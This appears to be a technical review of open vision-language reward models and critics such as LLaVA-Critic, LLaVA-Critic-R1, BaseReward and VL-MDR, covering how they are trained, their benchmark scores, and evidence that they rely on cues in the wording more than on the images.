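The questions in the pointwise part came from eight existing datasets, including ones on text in images and on medical scans. The answers came mostly from VLFeedback, a collection of answers by a dozen vision-language models. The scoring instructions came from seven benchmarks that already used a GPT model as the judge. GPT-4o received the image, question, answer and instructions, sometimes with a reference answer it had written earlier, and returned a score and an explanation of the score.

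The pairwise part reuses verdicts from three datasets.

| Source | Pairs | Origin of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback, one answer rated higher | 20,000 | GPT-4V's ratings |
| VLFeedback, equal ratings | 5,000 | GPT-4V's ratings |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | Human comparisons |
| RLHF-V | 5,700 | Human correction of a model's answer |

GPT-4o then explained each of these verdicts. For the last two sources, people made the choices, but a GPT model still wrote the explanations.

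The team fine-tuned the 7B and 72B versions of LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model, to reproduce the verdicts and reasons word for word. For each example, training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(token | image, instructions and preceding tokens),

where the sum covers every token of the verdict and the explanation. This is the ordinary loss for training a chatbot on example answers. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, it does not compare the scores of two answers. It also has no notion of a near miss. If the right score is 2, the loss depends only on the probability of "2", whether the model's other guesses are 3 or 6. And since an explanation may have 60 tokens and a score only one, most of the loss concerns the wording of the explanation.

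### One example, from image to score

One photograph in MMHal-Bench shows a slice of toast with nothing on it. The original LLaVA model answered yes when asked, "Is the jam on the bread made of strawberry?"

To evaluate this answer, a critic receives the photograph, the question, the answer and a rating scale. On MMHal-Bench's scale, 6 means very informative with no hallucination, 3 means uninformative with no hallucination, and 0 to 2 are for answers that contain a hallucination. The critic is instructed to write a short explanation before giving its rating.

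If an answer describes strawberry jam on toast that is bare in the image, a good critic might explain the error and then give a rating of 0 or 1. Because the model generates the rating after the explanation, a mistake in the explanation can affect the rating. If the critic wrongly states that red jam is visible, it will probably give a high rating.

In a pairwise comparison, the critic would also receive a second answer, such as "There is no jam on the bread." It would then choose the better answer or rate the two as equally good, and generate an explanation for its choice.

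A critic could also reach the right verdict without using the photograph. Hallucination tests often ask about objects that aren't in it, so a critic could do well by learning to mark down a plain "yes".

### Agreement with GPT-4o and with people

Xiong and colleagues first measured how closely the critic's scores matched GPT-4o's for answers to questions from the seven benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.754 for the 72B critic, against 0.634 for the LLaVA-OneVision model it started from. This was an in-domain test, because the critic had trained on the same benchmarks' scoring instructions.

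The LLaVA-Critic paper measures agreement with people using votes from WildVision Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two vision-language models. Excluding ties, the 72B critic agreed with the voters on 73.6% of pairs, roughly the same as GPT-4o. This is the stronger result because the voters' choices do not depend on a GPT model's judgments.

### Training a chatbot on the critic's preferences

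The team also used LLaVA-Critic to improve LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-OneVision wrote five answers to each question, and the critic compared every pair in both orders, which makes 20 comparisons per question. The answers that did best and worst in these comparisons became a preference pair for DPO. The improved model then wrote new answers, and the process ran for three rounds.

The team also ran the experiment using LLaVA-RLHF's reward model to choose the pairs. Both sets of pairs improved the chatbot, but LLaVA-Critic's gave better results on most of the open-ended tests.

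LLaVA-Critic's better results may not be due to its use of AI feedback instead of human feedback, because the two evaluators also differ in other ways. LLaVA-Critic started from a newer and stronger vision-language model and had far more training data, which included most of the human comparisons behind LLaVA-RLHF's reward model. GPT models also graded many of the tests, in some cases with the same scoring instructions that LLaVA-Critic had learned from, which gave an advantage to a critic that imitates GPT-4o. The experiment shows that LLaVA-Critic was the more useful tool for a developer in 2024, but not that GPT-4o's labels are better than people's.

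### What follows from GPT-4o's labels

When GPT-4o misread a chart, its wrong score went into the training set with a fluent justification. A critic that learned from such examples would repeat the error, and a test of agreement with GPT-4o would mark it correct. Of the results above, only the comparisons with human labels can reveal this kind of error.

GPT-4o already had the verdict when it wrote the explanations for the pairwise examples, so they justify that verdict and may not reflect what made one answer better. A critic trained on them could become good at defending any verdict.

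A critic may also favour answers that resemble its teacher's. Prometheus-Vision gave GPT-4V's answers the highest scores of any model, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether those answers were better or training on GPT-4V's text had biased the critic. The same question applies to LLaVA-Critic, whose teacher was GPT-4o.

### LLaVA-Critic-R1 and learning from verdicts alone

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, kept LLaVA-Critic's 40,000 pairs but threw away GPT's explanations and scoring criteria. They wanted the model to work out its own way of comparing answers. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. Here each attempt is a piece of reasoning that ends in a verdict, and its reward is

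r = 0.9 × r_pref + 0.1 × r_format.

The first term is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and verdict in the required format. Suppose the model makes four attempts, all in the required format, and only one verdict is correct. The rewards are 1.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the advantages are about +1.7 for the correct attempt and −0.6 for the others. If all four verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero and the pair has no effect on the weights.

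The reward ignores whether the reasoning is true, so a correct guess from the wording still earns full marks.

Training on verdicts worked much better than imitation. The table compares several ways of preparing the same base model. "Judging" is the average of two English benchmarks for reward models, "perception" covers seven tests of general questions about images, and "reasoning" covers nine harder tests, several in maths.

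| Preparation of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Judging | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 58.6 | 42.1 |
| Prompted to reason first | 62.0 | 57.4 | 43.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, format reward only | 62.6 | 57.4 | 43.9 |
| Imitation of GPT's verdicts and reasons | 62.5 | 56.8 | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 68.1 | 60.7 | 45.8 |

Training the base model to imitate all 113,000 LLaVA-Critic examples raised its judging accuracy by about one point, while reinforcement learning on the 40,000 pairs raised it by almost seven. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning gave an accuracy of 67.5. GPT's explanations therefore contributed very little for this base model, although GPT models still supplied many of the labels.

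More surprisingly, LLaVA-Critic-R1 also became better at answering questions, which its training never rewarded. Its average score on 22 answering tests rose from 53.4 to 56.4. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 5.7%, which is a relative figure that also includes the two judging benchmarks. ThinkLite-VL-7B, which started from the same model and trained directly on 70,000 questions with known answers, scored 56.7 on the answering tests, but that training lowered its judging accuracy to 57.2.

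Part of the improvement comes from reasoning before answering. The format reward alone produced about half of the gain on the reasoning tests, but it slightly lowered scores on the perception tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing answers taught the model to look at images more carefully, because it had to notice which answer contained invented details. That is plausible, but they did not train a version on the same pairs without the images. If that version improved as much, better perception could not be the explanation.

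The effect was smaller in other base models. Scores on the answering tests rose by about one point for Llama 3.2 11B Vision and for two versions of MiMo-VL, a strong open reasoning model. In the main training run, answering and judging improved together for about 200 steps, but answering peaked near step 350 and declined with further training.

### Choosing among its own answers

A model that can both answer and judge can select the best of its own answers. Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-Critic-R1 write 128 answers to each question, then judge them in a knockout tournament of 127 pairwise comparisons. The table shows the average accuracy on five benchmarks.

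| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 54.9% |
| Most common of 128 answers | 58.3% |
| Best of 128, chosen by untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.4% |
| Best of 128, chosen by LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 64.0% |
| At least one of the 128 is correct | 93.9% |

The two tournaments had the same candidates and differed only in the judge, so the gain of almost five points came from critic training. Accuracy rose most on MathVision, a set of competition maths problems with diagrams, from 30.6% with a single answer to 44.1% with the tournament. A developer has to weigh this improvement against the computation needed to generate 128 answers and make 127 comparisons for every question.

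The critic still missed the correct answer in many cases where one was available. The 30-point gap overstates the problem, since several of these benchmarks contain multiple-choice questions, and 128 attempts will often include the right letter by luck. Even so, Wang and colleagues note that benchmarks for reward models do not reveal this weakness.

### What the developers released

Sun and colleagues released the code, model and data for LLaVA-RLHF, and Lee and colleagues did the same for Prometheus-Vision. So anyone can retrain either model, but repeating the data collection for Prometheus-Vision would require access to GPT-4V.

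LMMs-Lab's *LLaVA-Critic* collection on Hugging Face contains the 7B and 72B critics, the full set of 113,000 examples and two LLaVA-OneVision chatbots. The *llava-critic-72b* page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

LMMs-Lab's *LLaVA-Critic-R1* collection contains four successors to LLaVA-Critic and the dataset for reinforcement learning. Two of the models build on Qwen2.5-VL, one on MiMo-VL and one on Llama 3.2 Vision. They have less documentation than the first critic. For example, the *LLaVA-Critic-R1-7B-Plus-Qwen* page has no model card and lists no licence, so a company would need to clarify the terms before using that model in a product.

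## Which open vision-language reward models followed, and how accurate are they?

After LLaVA-Critic, developers built scalar models, models that write a critique or a chain of reasoning before judging, and a model that scores answers on several criteria. The strongest have about 7 billion parameters and score between 71% and 82% on VL-RewardBench, an English benchmark on which GPT-4o scored 66%. No design leads on every benchmark, and some training sets draw on the same data as VL-RewardBench, which may inflate the scores.

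### Scalar models

IXC-2.5-Reward, from *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), is a 7-billion-parameter scalar model that accepts text, images and video. Skywork-VL Reward's scoring layer has just 3,584 weights, one for each number in the hidden state of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, started from the same Qwen model but used two layers:

r = w · SiLU(W h), where SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z).

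Here h is the hidden state, and W and w are the weights of the first and second layers. The SiLU function between them lets the score depend on combinations of features, which a single linear layer cannot do. Training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 2.8 million preference pairs from seven existing collections, and about a fifth of the pairs are text only.

Scalar models are fast because they process each answer once and generate no text. But a developer can't tell from a low score whether the problem is a misreading of the image, bad reasoning or just rudeness.

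### Models that write before they judge

MM-RLHF-Reward writes a critique of the answer, which a scoring layer then turns into a number. The model learns both tasks at the same time. Its data come from MM-RLHF, a collection of about 120,000 human comparisons, and people also annotated the critiques. The weakness of this design is that if the critique misses an error, the scoring layer has little information to base its score on.

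R1-Reward receives two answers, writes out its reasoning and ends with the number of the better answer. Like LLaVA-Critic-R1, it learns to reason by reinforcement learning, but it first learns to imitate written examples of reasoning. Its roughly 200,000 training pairs come from MM-RLHF and other public collections.

UnifiedReward is a judge for answers about images and for generated images and videos. Its successor, UnifiedReward-Think, reasons before giving a verdict.

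Reward models that reason before judging take longer to run. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) timed several reward models on VL-RewardBench using one graphics processor. UnifiedReward-Think needed about 1.5 seconds per pair and Skywork-VL Reward about 0.6. The difference grows in reinforcement learning. To rank eight answers to one prompt, Zhang and colleagues had R1-Reward compare every pair in both orders, which took 56 written judgements, whereas a scalar model needs eight scores.

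### VL-MDR and its 21 dimensions

Chen and colleagues wanted the speed of a scalar model with some of the explanation that a critic provides. Their model, VL-MDR, divides quality into 21 dimensions, such as object counting, object location, geometry and harmful content. It works in three steps:

1. From the image and question alone, it predicts which dimensions matter and keeps the top three.
2. It gives the answer a score s on each of these dimensions.
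3. It gives each dimension a weight α, with the three weights adding up to 1, and combines the scores:

R = α₁ × sigmoid(s₁) + α₂ × sigmoid(s₂) + α₃ × sigmoid(s₃).

Suppose the question is "How many red cars are outside the shop?" and the model selects counting, object attributes and location, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An answer with the wrong number might score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 after the sigmoid, for a total of 0.53. If the number were right and the counting score rose to 0.9, the total would be 0.88, and a developer could see that counting caused the difference.

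The loss differs from Bradley-Terry. For a gap δ between the scores of two answers, it is

loss = max(0, 0.3 − yδ) if one answer is better, and δ² if they are tied,

where y is +1 if the first answer is better and −1 if the second is. Once the better answer leads by 0.3, the loss is zero and the pair no longer changes the weights. Chen and colleagues apply this loss to each relevant dimension and to the overall score, and add a third term that trains the choice of dimensions.

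The training data began as 414,000 pairs from seven public collections, some labelled by people and some by AI models. Three large open vision-language models judged every pair, and the team kept the 321,000 on which all three agreed with the existing label. This removes mistakes, but also human preferences that differ from the models' judgments.

In a test on 200,000 of these pairs, a version with a single score reached 64.6% on VL-RewardBench, and the full design reached 70.8%. A version with 21 dimensions but no preference labels for each dimension reached 68.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on those labels, although this version still learned which dimensions were relevant.

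### Availability of weights and data

IXC-2.5-Reward is open source, and Zhang and colleagues describe R1-Reward as publicly available. Skywork-VL Reward has public weights but partly proprietary data. BaseReward's named datasets are all public, so another team with enough computing power (Zhang and colleagues used 64 Nvidia H100 processors) could rebuild most of its training set. Rebuilding VL-MDR's training set would also require new judgements from the three large models.

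### What the English benchmarks contain

Developers mostly compare these models on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Content | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | Hallucinations, reasoning and general questions | Existing or GPT-4o labels, checked by graduate students |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | Six domains, from short questions to coding | Paid experts for most long answers, existing answer keys for the rest |
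| MM-RLHF benchmark | 170 | Questions about images and videos, including safety | The team behind the MM-RLHF human comparisons |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 | Generated and edited images, mixed text and images, visual reasoning | Three annotators per pair or answer |

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, deliberately made their benchmark hard. They had four small vision-language models judge general and hallucination pairs from five existing preference datasets, and kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. Graduate students then discarded pairs with doubtful labels, which left 932. The other 318 pairs contain answers by GPT-4o and two other commercial models to exam and maths questions, and the two answers in each pair differ in length by less than 10%. GPT-4o drafted the labels for these pairs, and the students corrected them.

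The filter explains why many models score below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filtering models, scored 19.1% on hallucination pairs but 51.1% on reasoning pairs, which did not go through the filter. The filter also weakens Li and colleagues' conclusion that judges struggle more with perception than with reasoning. The judges' error rates were above 67% for recognising objects and 41.8% for reasoning, but the perception pairs were the ones that small models had already failed.

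*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers general correctness (623 pairs), general preference (654), knowledge (630), maths and coding (1,096), safety (1,008) and short questions about images (1,200). For knowledge and maths, both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they are similar in style. Experts also checked the reasoning behind each correct answer and rejected about 40% of the candidates for flawed reasoning. The best judges at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 72%.

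Half of the safety pairs test for bias. Each contains a photograph of a person and a question, such as whether the person is rich or poor. The answer labelled correct is always "unclear", so a model could get every pair right by always preferring "unclear", whatever the photograph shows, or every pair wrong by always preferring a definite answer. Llama 3.2 11B scored 20.9% on these pairs. The other half uses hateful memes, whose licence prevented their release, so the public version of the benchmark has 4,711 pairs.

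*DT2IT-MRM* (2026) describes the MM-RLHF benchmark's two measures, ordinary pairwise accuracy and a stricter one called Acc+, which counts a prompt as correct only if the model ranks all of its pairs correctly. Nearly all published Acc+ scores are multiples of 1/46, which suggests that the benchmark has only 46 prompts. If so, one prompt changes the Acc+ score by more than two points.

Three of the four tasks in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) involve judging images that a model has generated or edited. For these tasks, the team used nine AI judges to remove easy pairs, and three annotators compared the remaining answers. The team then dropped pairs with strong disagreement, ties or unclear preferences, about half of the total. The fourth task, visual reasoning, is closest to the other benchmarks. Its chosen answers have a correct result and reasoning that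 all three annotators accepted.

### Scores on VL-RewardBench

Chen and colleagues compiled the following scores. All the reward models in the table have about 7 billion parameters.

| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 34.3% | 21.8% | 54.6% | 31.9% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1% | 70.7% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 66.5% |
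| MM-RLHF-Reward | 45.0% | 50.5% | 57.6% | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| UnifiedReward | 76.2% | 58.6% | 65.0% | 62.8% | 66.6% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 80.1% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 66.2% | 68.6% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 77.4% | 72.5% | 65.6% | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 65.8% | 79.8% | 60.9% | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| VL-MDR | 71.3% | 75.2% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 71.8% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all pairs that the model gets right. Macro accuracy is the plain average of the three category scores:

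overall = (183 × general + 749 × hallucination + 318 × reasoning) / 1,250,

macro = (general + hallucination + reasoning) / 3.

Hallucination pairs make up 60% of the benchmark, so they have the most effect on the overall score. Skywork-VL Reward leads IXC-2.5-Reward by almost 7 points overall but by only 0.3 on the macro average, because IXC-2.5-Reward is much better on the small general category. Skywork-VL Reward is therefore the better choice for developers who mainly want to reduce hallucinations, but there is less reason to choose it for a general assistant.

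VL-MDR beats Skywork-VL Reward overall by one pair out of 1,250. On a benchmark this size, chance alone makes a score of 73% uncertain by about 2.5 points either way.

LLaVA-Critic 7B scored 41.2% overall in the same comparison, although its category scores imply about 46%. BaseReward is not in the table, but Zhang and colleagues report 82.2% for it, and 84.4% when they average its scores with a second model's. Its own category scores, weighted by the sizes above, would give 86%. The team may have grouped the pairs differently, so BaseReward's category and macro scores are hard to compare with those in the table.

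Skywork-VL Reward and VL-MDR both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so preference training more than doubled that model's score. Some of this gain may come from training on data from the same sources as the benchmark. Li and colleagues drew VL-RewardBench's general and hallucination pairs from VLFeedback, WildVision, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. VL-MDR's training data includes four of these five, and BaseReward was also trained on RLAIF-V. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on RLAIF-V alone, it reached 92.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs but only 61.2% on Multimodal RewardBench's correctness pairs, many of which also depend on spotting visual errors. Unless developers remove the benchmark's pairs from their training data, a high hallucination score is weak evidence that a model will catch errors in new kinds of answers.

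### Different rankings on Multimodal RewardBench

Published overall scores on Multimodal RewardBench are hard to compare because papers mix two ways of averaging. Some figures weight each category by its number of pairs, while others give seven categories equal weight. In Chen and colleagues' table, VL-MDR's 69.0% is a weighted figure, but GPT-4o's 70.8% is not. Weighting all the category scores by the number of pairs gives these results for the public version:

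| Model | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| R1-Reward | 82.2% |
| BaseReward | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% |
| VL-MDR | 69.0% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 68.0% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 67.9% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 66.7% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 65.7% |

BaseReward and GPT-4o are level here, although BaseReward appears to lead by two points in its own paper. MM-RLHF-Reward is ahead of Skywork-VL Reward, despite being barely above chance on VL-RewardBench. Its lead comes from the bias pairs, on which it scored 92.9% and Skywork-VL Reward scored 62.0%. Without them, Skywork-VL Reward would be about a point ahead.

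A large gap on these benchmarks can also make little difference in training. Skywork-VL Reward and MM-RLHF-Reward are 23 points apart on VL-RewardBench. Chen and colleagues had several reward models, including these two, label preference pairs, then used each set to train the same LLaVA-OneVision chatbot with DPO. On one test of everyday requests, the chatbot's score rose from 67.8 to 77.6 with Skywork-VL Reward and to 76.2 with MM-RLHF-Reward.

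### Comparing designs on the same data

Most published models differ in both data and design. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of design by training several designs on the same 200,000 pairs. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and examples of reasoning for the designs that needed them. The table gives equal weight to each category of both benchmarks.

| Design | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
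|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 64.5% | 75.6% |
| Critique, then score | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| Judge that outputs only its choice | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Judge that reasons, trained by imitation | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| R1-Reward, with reinforcement learning added | 82.2% | 71.4% |

R1-Reward leads the scalar model by 18 points on Multimodal RewardBench and trails it by 4 on VL-RewardBench. About 12 of the 18 points come from two of the seven categories, bias and coding. The scalar model scored 42.9% on bias and 49.3% on coding, while R1-Reward scored 99.6% and 79.6%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more training data on those subjects could let a scalar model catch up, and they chose the scalar design for BaseReward partly because it takes less compute to run. They also found R1-Reward sensitive to the wording of its instructions and the order of the two answers.

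They then varied the scalar design. Replacing the single scoring layer with two layers and a SiLU function raised overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5%. Three layers gave 71.4%, four gave 69.1% and five gave 73.5%. There is no obvious reason for accuracy to fall and then rise, so some of these differences, including part of the two-layer advantage, may be due to chance.

Two common corrections did not help. One penalises scores far from zero with the term λ × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², and accuracy generally fell as λ increased. The other divides each score by the logarithm of the answer's length so that long answers gain less, but this brought no improvement on its own.

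The choice of base model had a larger effect. With Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 71.1% with 3 billion parameters to 79.8% with 7 billion and 82.8% with 32 billion. With InternVL3, going from 2 to 8 billion parameters added only one percentage point.

### Text-only preferences and multimodal judging

BaseReward's most surprising result concerns text-only preference data. Zhang and colleagues trained the same vision-language model separately on each dataset, then tested each version on both image and text-only benchmarks.

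| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench (macro) | MM-RLHF benchmark | Multimodal RewardBench | RewardBench (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward data, images | 200,000 | 75.6% | 89.4% | 67.9% | 76.6% |
| MMPR, images | 2 million | 78.7% | 64.1% | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| RLAIF-V, images | 83,000 | 73.2% | 72.4% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| Olmo-2, text | 378,000 | 59.8% | 80.0% | 71.4% | 81.6% |
| Tulu-3, text | 65,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% | 70.1% | 79.9% |
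| Ultra-Hard, text | 63,000 | 56.1% | 82.3% | 68.4% | 84.0% |

The paper gives 61.7% in one place for the R1-Reward data on Multimodal RewardBench, but its category scores work out to 67.9%. With that correction, text-only training matches or slightly beats image training on this benchmark. It also beats two of the three image datasets on the MM-RLHF benchmark, but it is at least 13 points behind on VL-RewardBench.

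Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of text data to its many examples about safety and maths. A model can learn from text that a proof with a missing step is worse than a complete one, and apply this to a geometry problem with a diagram. Learning from text alone to notice when a response mentions a passenger who isn't in the photograph is harder, and the versions trained on text got only about 58% to 63% of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs right.

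The text-trained versions did well on Multimodal RewardBench's short questions about images, scoring 83% to 86%. The wrong answers to these questions are just other options or numbers, so a reward model has few differences in style to exploit. The underlying vision-language model apparently kept its ability to read images even though its preference training included no images.

These experiments show that text preferences can replace image preferences on some tests. They don't measure how much text preferences add to a training set that already contains image preferences. BaseReward was trained on both and scores higher on VL-RewardBench than any version in the table, but it also used 14 times as many pairs as the version with the R1-Reward data.

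The transfer did not work in the other direction, as adding image preferences to the text data brought no gain on text-only benchmarks. Ordinary language models trained on the same text data also did better on those benchmarks than the vision-language model. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise keeping a separate reward model for text and choosing between the two based on the input. This makes sense for their Qwen model, but the best choice may depend on the base model. A version built on InternVL3 8B scored 86.0% on RewardBench, compared with 80.9% for the one built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

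### BaseReward in reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues also used BaseReward to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL chatbot with GRPO. The training questions had known answers, so they could compare BaseReward with a rule that gives 1 point for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A combined scheme gave correct answers 1 point and all others the sigmoid of BaseReward's score.

| Reward | MathVista (maths) | LLaVA-Wild (conversation) | Hallucination test |
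|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.8 | 82.3 | 43.1 |
| Exact match only | 63.1 | 80.3 | 46.3 |
| R1-Reward | 61.2 | 82.7 | 44.9 |
| BaseReward | 60.9 | 84.0 | 45.4 |
| Exact match and BaseReward | 64.3 | 85.0 | 47.5 |

The combination did best on all three tests. BaseReward alone made the chatbot slightly worse at maths, so even a leading reward model is a poor substitute for checking answers against known correct ones. The paper reports R1-Reward slightly ahead of BaseReward on MathVista and one general test, although it states that BaseReward won on every benchmark. BaseReward was better on the other seven measures and much faster.

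### Results from 2026

Frontier models now score much higher than GPT-4o, the usual point of comparison for the models above. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, GPT-4o averages 59.7%, while Gemini 3 Pro averages 76.3% and scores between 74% and 80% on each of the four tasks. The best open model that Hu and colleagues tested, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-32B, averages 64.6%. Annotators agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, but the team had already removed pairs that caused disagreement, so this is a generous estimate of human accuracy.

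Specialised reward models have quickly become outdated. On the reasoning pairs with text-only answers, UnifiedReward scored 55.1%, barely above the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was built on (53.7%) and far below Qwen3-VL-32B (69.9%) and GPT-5 (83.8%). Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on the output of older systems have trouble judging the output of newer ones.

Later results are a little higher. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.1% on generated images and 77.4% on edited ones. With written criteria, it scored 78.9% and 79.2%. UnifiedReward-Think reached 66.0% on generated images. In *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026), a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B averaged 77.0%, the largest advance among open-weight base models.

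Other developers are trying to make reward models more efficient. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces a reward model that scores several answers in a single pass and a benchmark in which people ranked eight answers to each of 240 questions.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without human preference labels. They left Qwen3-VL unchanged and trained only a linear scoring layer, which has 2,048 weights in the smallest version. Each chosen answer was a real caption from the web, and most rejected answers were the same caption with an error, such as a blue fence in place of a red one. The scoring layer takes its input from the middle of the network, which worked better than the usual last layer. The version built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 72.4% overall on VL-RewardBench, about the same as Skywork-VL Reward.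 Its macro accuracy was only 64.9%, because it got fewer than half of the general pairs right. Training on altered captions evidently teaches a model little about which open-ended answers people prefer.

### Why accuracy does not show grounding

These scores don't show whether a model used the image, because the visually correct answer is often also better written. In one pair from Multimodal RewardBench, the question is how many directions a car can take at a traffic light. The chosen answer lists three directions and explains that they match the arrows on a sign. The rejected answer gives the number as two, in a single sentence. A reward model could get this pair right by reading the sign or by preferring the more detailed answer.

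If the correct answer is also the better written one in 80% of a benchmark's pairs, a model that ignores every image and picks the better writing scores 80%. So does a model that reads the image correctly in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest, since half of its guesses are right. The first model would be useless for catching a fluent description of something that isn't in the image.

Benchmark designers can reduce this problem by matching answer lengths or taking both answers from the same model, but other cues remain. In the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, some answers include images, such as sketches, and others are only text. On pairs with one of each, GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time when the better answer included an image, but only 38.9% when it was text-only. This suggests a strong preference for answers with images, regardless of what the images show, which would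 not be visible in GPT-5's average accuracy on these pairs.

Two models with similar accuracy can also have learned different things. Two scoring layers were trained on different halves of the caption method's altered captions. One half had errors that an older image-text model could easily detect, and the other had errors that it mostly missed. The layers' accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench differed by only 0.6 points (59.7% and 60.3%, excluding the bias pairs), but on VL-RewardBench, one was 6.4 points more accurate on hallucinations and the other was 6.6 points more accurate on reasoning.

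A third scoring layer was trained on the chatbot's own correct and incorrect answers. When it chose among 16 captions, the share mentioning objects absent from the image was 5.1 points lower than for the chatbot's default captions. But it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, lower than two layers trained on altered captions (66.9% and 68.2%), neither of which reduced these errors.

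## Do reward models trained on image preferences learn from the images?

Reward models trained on image preferences learn less from the images than their accuracy suggests. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues trained reward models on three image datasets and found that removing every image lowered accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset by only 1.2 points. The models had learned cues in the wording of the answers. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on those pairs to 68.1% on pairs from the other datasets, where the cues often fail. A change to the training loss recovered about 10 of the 23 lost points. These results don't prove that the models ignore the images, and some of the data suggest they use them a little.

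### Three datasets and nine tests

Li and colleagues built scalar reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model. They kept the vision encoder fixed and trained the rest of each model with the Bradley-Terry loss on one of three datasets. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from all three and made sure no image appeared in both the training and test sets.

| Dataset | Training prompts | How the pairs arose | Chosen answer is longer |
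|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 79,258 | GPT-4V rated four answers to each prompt | 59.8% |
| POVID | 16,336 | GPT-4V inserted errors into a good answer | 31.5% |
| RLHF-V | 5,265 | People corrected the errors in a model's answer | 67.8% |

An out-of-distribution test uses a dataset the model was not trained on. The three matching tests average 91.4%, and the six out-of-distribution tests average 68.1%.

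| Trained on | VLFeedback pairs | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The model trained on POVID got all 400 POVID test pairs right but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. Both datasets are about hallucinations, so a change of subject can't explain the failure. The amount of data also explains little. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 prompts, fewer than RLHF-V has, the out-of-distribution accuracy of a model trained on it fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

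Some of the 23-point drop may reflect different labeling standards. Li and colleagues assume that all three datasets use the same standard for a good answer, but GPT-4V rated the VLFeedback answers for helpfulness and ethics as well as accuracy, while RLHF-V's annotators corrected only hallucinations. If a reward model applied one standard accurately, its scores could still conflict with labels based on the other.

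### Accuracy without the images

Li and colleagues then removed the images from training, from testing or from both, and measured accuracy on matching data.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | 91.4% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 90.1% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
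| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 88.5% |

Since guessing gives 50%, comparing 90.1% with 91.4% directly gives the text-only models credit for luck. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a study of vision-language models that answer questions, corrects for this by measuring how much of the accuracy above chance remains without images:

retention = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance).

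For the models that had no images in training or testing, retention is (90.1 − 50) / (91.4 − 50) = 0.97. So the text alone was enough for nearly all of these models' performance on matching data.

The last row of the table is more informative about the ordinary models, because they trained with images and lost them only at test time. On VLFeedback, accuracy fell by 4.6 points and retention was 0.88. The images may have contributed that much, or the model may have performed badly on an unfamiliar kind of input. The differences on RLHF-V are too small to interpret. The fall from 87.0% to 85.5% is six of the 400 test pairs.

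### How the wording reveals the label

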